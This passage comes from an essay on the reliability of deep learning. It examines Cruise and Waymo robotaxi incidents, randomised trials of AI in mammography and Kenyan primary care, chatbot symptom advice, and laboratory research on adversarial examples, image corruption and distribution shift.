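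The car stopped, but its software had wrongly registered a side impact, so it moved off again a twentieth of a second later to pull over to the kerb. It dragged the woman about 20 feet before a wheel slipped and triggered another stop. Without that stop, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so nothing had broken and the design itself was inadequate. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports from Exponent's analysis that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. At least the first error is the kind of perception problem that engineers usually give to trained networks. Letting the car move without human approval just after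 it had hit something that might be a person was a design choice.

A human driver would probably have done better after the impact than before it. Exponent doubted that a human driver could have reacted in time to avoid the woman, though Koopman notes that some would have braked when the Nissan hit her. Exponent also concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

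Cruise's chief executive called the event an "edge case" and kept the fleet running. Cruise staff left the dragging out of their first reports to NHTSA and showed journalists a video that ended at the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that the DMV's reasons included a failure to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. The public knows this case in detail largely because Cruise commissioned and published outside reviews in response to the scandal.

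### Waymo and school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By early December, schools had counted six such cases in Atlanta and 20 in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district's lawyer wrote that a student was still in the road in one of the Austin cases (Michigan Public, 2025).

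Waymo explained the failure in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has long had a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and the feature then made it drive on. The predictor is probably a trained network, but Waymo did not say whether retraining caused the change. Waymo's remedy gave staying stopped for the bus priority over moving out of its way.

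Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It attributed only 12 citations to this behaviour, which leaves at least eight of Austin's 20 cases unexplained. Austin's school district said the twentieth came after Waymo had declared the problem fixed. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving at the times children get on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

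NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

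The worker made the mistake, but the car needed help because its software had not settled the question. The NTSB has not yet said what the worker could see or whether the software would have kept the car stationary without an answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting, so the robotaxi behaved no worse than the human drivers around it. Remote assistance is meant to be a safeguard, but here it did harm because the worker's answer turned a safe stop into a violation.

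Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the remedy was complete. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, since the period after it is several times longer than the period before. But passing a stopped bus is illegal every time, and a complete fix would have left almost no cases.

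Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). If that is correct, something changed, because at the autumn 2025 rate of about six cases a month, Austin would have recorded another 20 or more over the school months up to November 2026. Waymo has not said whether its cars now recognise buses better, follow a stricter rule or avoid them, and investigators are still examining the cause of the incidents after the November 2025 update.

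### Waymo in freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after more than a year of trips with employees. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025) reports that the company had staged rare events on test tracks, such as cars flipping over, and trained its software on thousands of synthetic scenarios. Construction and police activity both later caused trouble, and one of Waymo's engineering directors had said when the rides opened that they can be different on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

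*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator NHTSA, first describes six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April 2026, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and that police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

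Waymo then stopped freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 cars. It said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The distinction matters to the dispute about deep learning because failing to recognise a construction zone suggests a fault in a perception network. If the cars instead ranked another hazard above the cones, the fault may lie in the part of the system that weighs risks, which could be learned, written by hand or both. The filing does not give the number of incidents of each kind, and its field for the cause is blank. Waymo's update addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June.

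On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with people behind the wheel.

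Waymo must now show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By 18 November, the DMV had given no date for lifting the ban, and neither it nor Waymo had explained why the June update failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the cars failed to detect the closure on Route 101 or detected it and drove in anyway.

### Flooded streets and the child in Santa Monica

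On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. The error was therefore in the decision rather than in perception, although Waymo doesn't say whether a network or a written rule produced that decision. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and, as an interim remedy, kept them away from places and weather in which fast roads might flood. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. Avoiding conditions that a system can't handle is a sound precaution, but in this case it depends on people predicting where the water will be.

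A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how she got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

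A human driver at the same speed could quite possibly have hit her harder. A car at 17 mph covers 25 feet every second, so a driver who took one second longer to react would have travelled that much further before braking. But a cautious driver might have been going more slowly. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs only about a third as much at 10 mph as at 17 mph. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, only 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

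The NTSB's preliminary report does not give the speed at impact or compare the car with a human driver. When NHTSA opened its own investigation, it asked in *ODI Resume* (2026) whether the car was careful enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. If it was not, the likely cause is a missing or inadequate requirement about driving near schools, since nothing so far indicates that the car was slow to detect the girl.

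### New cases and repeated fixes

Most of Waymo's failures involved familiar things, such as school buses, cones and standing water. The cars went wrong when one of these called for unusual behaviour, such as remaining stopped for a bus that seemed to be waiting for them. Waymo had also named freeway construction as a difficulty before the service opened. Koopman's example of an overturned double trailer, by contrast, concerns an object that is missing from the training images. Waymo's failures fit the critics' claim that edge cases do not run out, but they indicate that much of the difficulty is in deciding what to do rather than in recognising things.

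Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he would expect an end-to-end learned system to struggle with rare situations that have special rules. For example, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He offers this only as a possible explanation. Waymo says that a feature overrode a correct stop, which suggests another explanation for at least some of the incidents. Written rules can also conflict in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

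The critics' argument about patches is better supported. Waymo's November 2025 update addressed one way its cars illegally passed school buses, but two months later a car illegally passed one in another way. On freeways, the measures taken in April did not prevent the incidents in May, and the June update did not prevent those in November. Each fix may have corrected the exact fault that engineers had found. A general concept of a closed road would have covered all of these cases, but Waymo's cars evidently lacked one, whichever component was to blame.

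Waymo replies that these failures hurt few people, that it fixes them quickly and that its cars are safer overall. The injury record is good, as Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases covered by its recall or in the November incidents on Route 101, but so few cases are weak evidence of safety. By early December 2025, 26 illegal passes had been counted in Austin and Atlanta. By the rule of three, 26 passes without a collision show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 12 per cent of such passes would end in one. The true figure is surely far lower, because the cars can still detect and brake for a child while passing a bus, but there is too little data to establish how much lower.

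Waymo's updates were fast. It finished the November rollout eight weeks after the first school-bus incident that it linked to the defect, and the June rollout six weeks after the May freeway incidents. A company that owns its whole fleet can change every car in days, which no licensing authority can do with human drivers. This speed is less reassuring when the same kind of incident happens again. Updates can also spread faults quickly, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when it introduced the school-bus defect across the fleet.

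Waymo's low injury rate already includes harm from failures like these. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an average driver can reasonably give these rates more weight than a list of incidents. The rates are less helpful to a school district, which wants to know how the cars behave around its buses.

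Incident reports can show that a failure exists and that it recurred after a fix, but not how often it happens. That would require the number of stopped buses or closed lanes that Waymo's cars encountered, including those they handled correctly, and Waymo has not published it. Detection also varies by city. Austin reported so many cases partly because its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while Atlanta depended on witnesses. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus laws, but the estimate is very uncertain without the number of buses encountered.

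Incidents also come in clusters. The 13 freeway incursions in the recall filing happened on three dates, because several cars with the same software reached the same closures. Counting them as 13 independent failures would exaggerate how many situations the software mishandles. But sharing software also means that if one Waymo mishandles a closure, every other Waymo that arrives may do the same until someone intervenes, whereas human drivers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

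## Trials and field studies in medicine

Waymo has to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Medical researchers can avoid such an estimate by running a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to either care that involves a network or ordinary care. In a large trial the two groups will be alike in almost every other way, so a difference in results comes from the network, how staff used it, or luck. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), breast screening and colonoscopy have the strongest evidence of this kind. The largest trial of AI in cancer screening is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence).

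### How MASAI divided the work

Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or an AI-supported one.

In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a deep learning system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. Radiologists made every recall decision, with instructions to recall the 1 per cent of women with the highest risk, except for obvious false alarms. The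 software failed to score 0.8 per cent of examinations, and those went through the normal procedure.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists with AI found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51) than radiologists without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

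### Cancers that surfaced between screenings

Finding more cancers is only useful if some of them would have done harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

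NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* presented this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the difference is only 11 cancers. With counts of 82 and 93, the standard deviation of the difference is about √(82 + 93), or 13, so two equally good procedures could easily differ by 11. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 per cent. The trial narrowly met this goal, as the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18 per cent increase.

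Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. The difference is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced during the two years of follow-up. Apart from any due to chance, the other 65 were either cancers that would have surfaced after follow-up ended or cancers that would never have troubled the woman (overdiagnosis).

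Overdiagnosis raises sensitivity because each harmless cancer detected adds one to both the number caught and the total. If standard screening had caught 65 more cancers and prevented none of its 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 327/420, or 77.9 per cent, which would have closed more than half of the gap with AI.

Early detection is still the more likely explanation for most of the extra cancers. Hernström and colleagues found that these were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if AI support led radiologists to find cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in those rounds. It will take longer to establish whether AI support saves lives.

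### What the radiologists contributed

MASAI tested radiologists working with a network, and the radiologists often overruled it. Lång and colleagues report that the software put 490 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group in the highest-risk category. Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have caused as many as 301 false alarms on top of the 617 that occurred, an increase of almost half. Radiologists also found 36 cancers, 15 per cent of the total, in women with scores below 10.

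Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 examinations. This is an argument for giving the software more independence. But the radiologists knew that the scores were low, so they may have looked less carefully and missed cancers that were visible.

The trial can't show whether the benefit came from the risk scores, the marks or the second reading of high-risk cases. It also took place at one reading centre with one kind of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the software too much over time. "Our study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI," Gommers said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

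*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered more than 460,000 women in routine screening in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. They chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than MASAI's, but it covers many more sites.

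Newer software does not necessarily catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 per cent. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening, so no reader of the images could find them all.

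AI can also choose women for further tests. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software picked out women who had clear mammograms but a high estimated risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This is good evidence that the scan helps women the software selects. It doesn't show how much the selection adds, since MRI might also find cancers in women chosen another way.

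### Earlier networks that failed in new hospitals

The critics' best-known medical examples are older. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They measured how often a network gave a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. For a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, the figure was 93 per cent on new X-rays from those systems and 82 per cent on X-rays from a third.

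The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other, so identifying the system was a good way to predict the disease. This method doesn't work for X-rays from a hospital that was not in the training data.

Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 with networks for detecting COVID-19. The training images of infected and uninfected patients often came from different sources, and the networks used cues such as text markers on the film and the position of the patient's shoulders. They were nearly perfect on images from the same sources as the training images and much worse on images from other hospitals.

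Emma Beede and colleagues watched nurses in Thai clinics use Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. They reported in 2020 that it had rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics lacked a dark room for taking them, and slow internet connections caused delays. Refusing to grade a blurred image is safer than guessing, but patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong.

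Later systems have done better. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported on Google's system in nine Thai clinics, with more than 7,600 patients. It detected 91 per cent of the cases that threatened sight, while specialists reading the same images detected 85 per cent, with about the same rate of false alarms. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, made on machines from several manufacturers. The system could not have achieved its result in the MASAI trial by recognising the hospital, because all the women were in the same programme and were examined on the same type of machine.

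Developers made these gains partly by training on more varied data and partly by controlling how clinics used the software. A hospital with different machines or patients still needs to test the software on its own cases.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Medical language models have less clearly defined tasks than software that scores mammograms. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses one to check the work of clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training and an internship. The tool, AI Consult, reads their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. They must acknowledge a red signal but can then ignore it.

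Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among those who did. The absolute reductions were about 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points, which implies that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half.

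However, the raters judged written records, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

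*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) then tested patients' health on a larger scale, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group, again not a significant difference. Blinded reviewers did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. One officer told Michigan Public that AI Consult had helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

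The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Assuming groups of equal size, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer treatment failures to 0.8 more, and it would be wider if it accounted for each officer treating many patients. If treatment failures fell by 16 per cent, as diagnostic errors had in the earlier study, the drop would be only 0.3 percentage points. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so better decisions may hardly change how many are well two weeks later.

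The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, describes the tool as safe. Reviewers judged more than 90 per cent of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, and linked no serious adverse event to the tool. With no such event among roughly 4,850 patients, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate is about one in 1,600, by the rule of three. This estimate applies to use of the tool by clinicians who could reject its advice, and up to a tenth of the red alerts may have warranted rejection.

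### Chatbots and the public

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no clinician to check its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios about an illness and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

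When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 45 per cent. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people using the models, and chose the right action about as often.

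Part of the problem was that people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but people did not always adopt the correct suggestions. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

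Users were only partly to blame for the gap. Doctors have to ask about symptoms that a patient doesn't know are important, but the direct test gave the models all of these in advance. Tests with simulated patients did not reveal the problem either. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did.

The participants were not actually ill, and the models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher medical exam scores would not prove that, because exam scores mostly did not predict how well people did with the models in this study.

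### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 55 per cent more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

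He was closer to being right about image analysis than about jobs. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which AI read mammograms at least as accurately as radiologists. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which AI alone outperformed radiologists, including those who used AI. But radiologists do more than read images, and in many places the law is unclear about who is responsible if software makes the decision alone.

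MASAI's 44 per cent cut in readings could eventually let screening programmes work with fewer radiologists. For now they are short of radiologists, and new guidelines that extend screening to younger and older women will add to the work.

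## Laboratory tests on altered and unfamiliar images

When a network fails in a new hospital, the patients, machines and staff practices may all be different, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the network fixed and change only the image. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, or the simpler CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes such as horses and trucks.

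### Small changes chosen to cause errors

Training shifts a network's connections in the direction that reduces its error. The same calculation can be used to alter an image, by keeping the connections fixed and shifting the pixels in the direction that increases the error. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, labelled a set of normal-looking altered photographs "ostrich".

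Random noise does far less harm than changes designed to fool a network. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. Designed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of these changes also worked on other networks, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need a copy of the target network. In tests on two multi-layer digit networks, changes designed for one fooled the other 7 or 20 per cent of the time, depending on which network they were designed for, while somewhat larger random noise never did.

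Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's connection strengths and J the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel on the error. The formula uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The resulting change, η, is added to the image.

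Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a unit that adds up n weighted pixel values. If the weights have an average size m, raising the values with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε changes the sum by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are about equally large, they change the sum by only about εm√n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 pixel values, so the deliberate change has roughly 390 times the effect of a random one.

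This arithmetic is right for a single sum, but deep networks are more complicated. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the adversarial direction than in random ones, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. The method still works, and one of Goodfellow's digit networks misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

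### How far defences have come

The main defence, adversarial training, adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set. It cut the digit network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Later attacks take many steps and are harder to resist. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks, which may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Its April 2026 results for CIFAR-10 include these:

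| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Best entry, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best entry on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22 per cent of ordinary images and 42.66 per cent of images altered to cause errors.

Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's true accuracy under attack, because an image counts as a success if the attacks people have tried fail. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 entry dropped from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent when someone tried another attack. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every possible attack.

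The best CIFAR-10 entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips. This estimate is discouraging for proponents of scaling, although it assumes current training methods.

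Three members of the team then classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network, and got about 64 per cent right. If people could also classify all the images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be about 90 per cent, the same as the predicted ceiling. The attack had changed some pictures so much that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without 727 such images, the network scores 79 per cent and people about 96. Part of the original gap therefore came from a fault in the test, but a difference of 17 points is still large for a task with ten classes. The comparison also favours people somewhat, since the attacks targeted only the network.

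Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. The table shows a loss of only about one point, but its best defended network is larger than the ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended networks with ordinary ones of the same design. On ImageNet, 30 defended networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images, and scored 46.7 per cent under attack. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the defence improves overall accuracy only when attackers alter more than about 15 per cent of the images. A developer might still want the defence when attacks are rarer, if errors under attack would be especially dangerous.

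More recent models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tested two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both lost accuracy under attack.

### Blur, snow and noise

Most cameras will never be attacked, but all of them have to work in bad conditions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and artificial snow, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C measures average performance over changes not tailored to the network, whereas an adversarial test searches for the worst small change to each image.

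The networks they tested had been trained only on clean photographs. ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, had an error rate of 23.9 per cent on clean images, 45 per cent lower than AlexNet's 43.5 per cent. On images corrupted by effects such as snow and blur, its error rate was only 23 per cent lower on average.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 newer models on altered images, including corrupted photographs, pictures partly covered by geometric patterns, and artistic versions of familiar objects. The failure rate, or how often a change turned a correct answer into a wrong one, fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. By their formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion training images lowers the failure rate only from 36 to 23 per cent.

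A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger fall, of 13.4 points. These two trends overlap, because the larger models had usually trained on more data. Data selection also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3 per cent, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many, less carefully selected images. Six people also took a simplified test with ten classes and one type of pattern. They scored above 93 per cent even with the heaviest pattern, while the accuracy of most models in the same test often dropped sharply with the lightest one.

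### New photographs of familiar things

A network can also do worse on clean, ordinary photographs that are new to it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure for collecting ImageNet's test images as closely as they could. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images, known as ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent.

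One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test. In that case, newer networks should have lost more of their advantage on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. The results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network scoring 70 per cent on the old test would score about 57.5 per cent on the new one, and a network scoring 80 per cent would score about 68.6 per cent. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one.

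Much of the drop came from how Recht and colleagues chose the new images. They tried to match the difficulty of the old test by asking several people whether each image showed the labelled object. With so few answers per image, some unclear images got good scores by luck, which made the new test harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the scores again and corrected for this bias, which left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, discuss the suggestion that images showing several objects may account for some of the rest. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence that networks are fragile than it first seemed, but it shows how much a reported accuracy depends on which test images are chosen.

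### Accuracy on the line

Larger differences appear when a network is used in a new place. The WILDS benchmark collects ten examples, which *Wild-Time* (2022) describes as ranging from medical images to satellite pictures and computer code. In the image tests, the new cases come from other hospitals, wildlife cameras or parts of the world. But *WILDS* (2020) explains that the benchmark uses datasets with large drops in performance and leaves out real changes that caused none. Its results therefore can't show how often moving a network to a new place lowers performance.

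Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that straight-line relationships like the one for ImageNetV2 are common. They hold for satellite and wildlife images in WILDS, and across different network designs, amounts of data and lengths of training. This supports the case for scaling, because developers who improve a network on familiar images can usually expect it to improve on unfamiliar ones too.

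The same lines also support the critics, because networks on them do worse on the new images than on the old, and a developer can't know how much worse without testing in the new setting. The relationship between accuracy on old and new images was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images from different hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can even reverse, so that networks that do better on familiar data do worse on new data, if the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features.

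CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost less accuracy on unfamiliar images than networks usually do. It was trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, and can classify a photograph by choosing the best-fitting caption from a list. Its largest version and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored about 76 per cent on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60 per cent and ResNet-101 only 25.

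This large improvement came without training on ImageNet's own labelled examples. As with ARC-AGI-3, critics can reply that the training data had become broader, because the web contains many sketches. But a large training set is not enough by itself. Zimmerli and colleagues found that most CLIP models did worse than expected for their amount of training data, judging by other models' results, probably because web captions are of uneven quality.

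### Can a network tell that it is out of its depth?

A network that makes mistakes on unfamiliar images could still be safe if it gave a warning. Most image classifiers produce a confidence score for each answer. A network is calibrated if these scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct.

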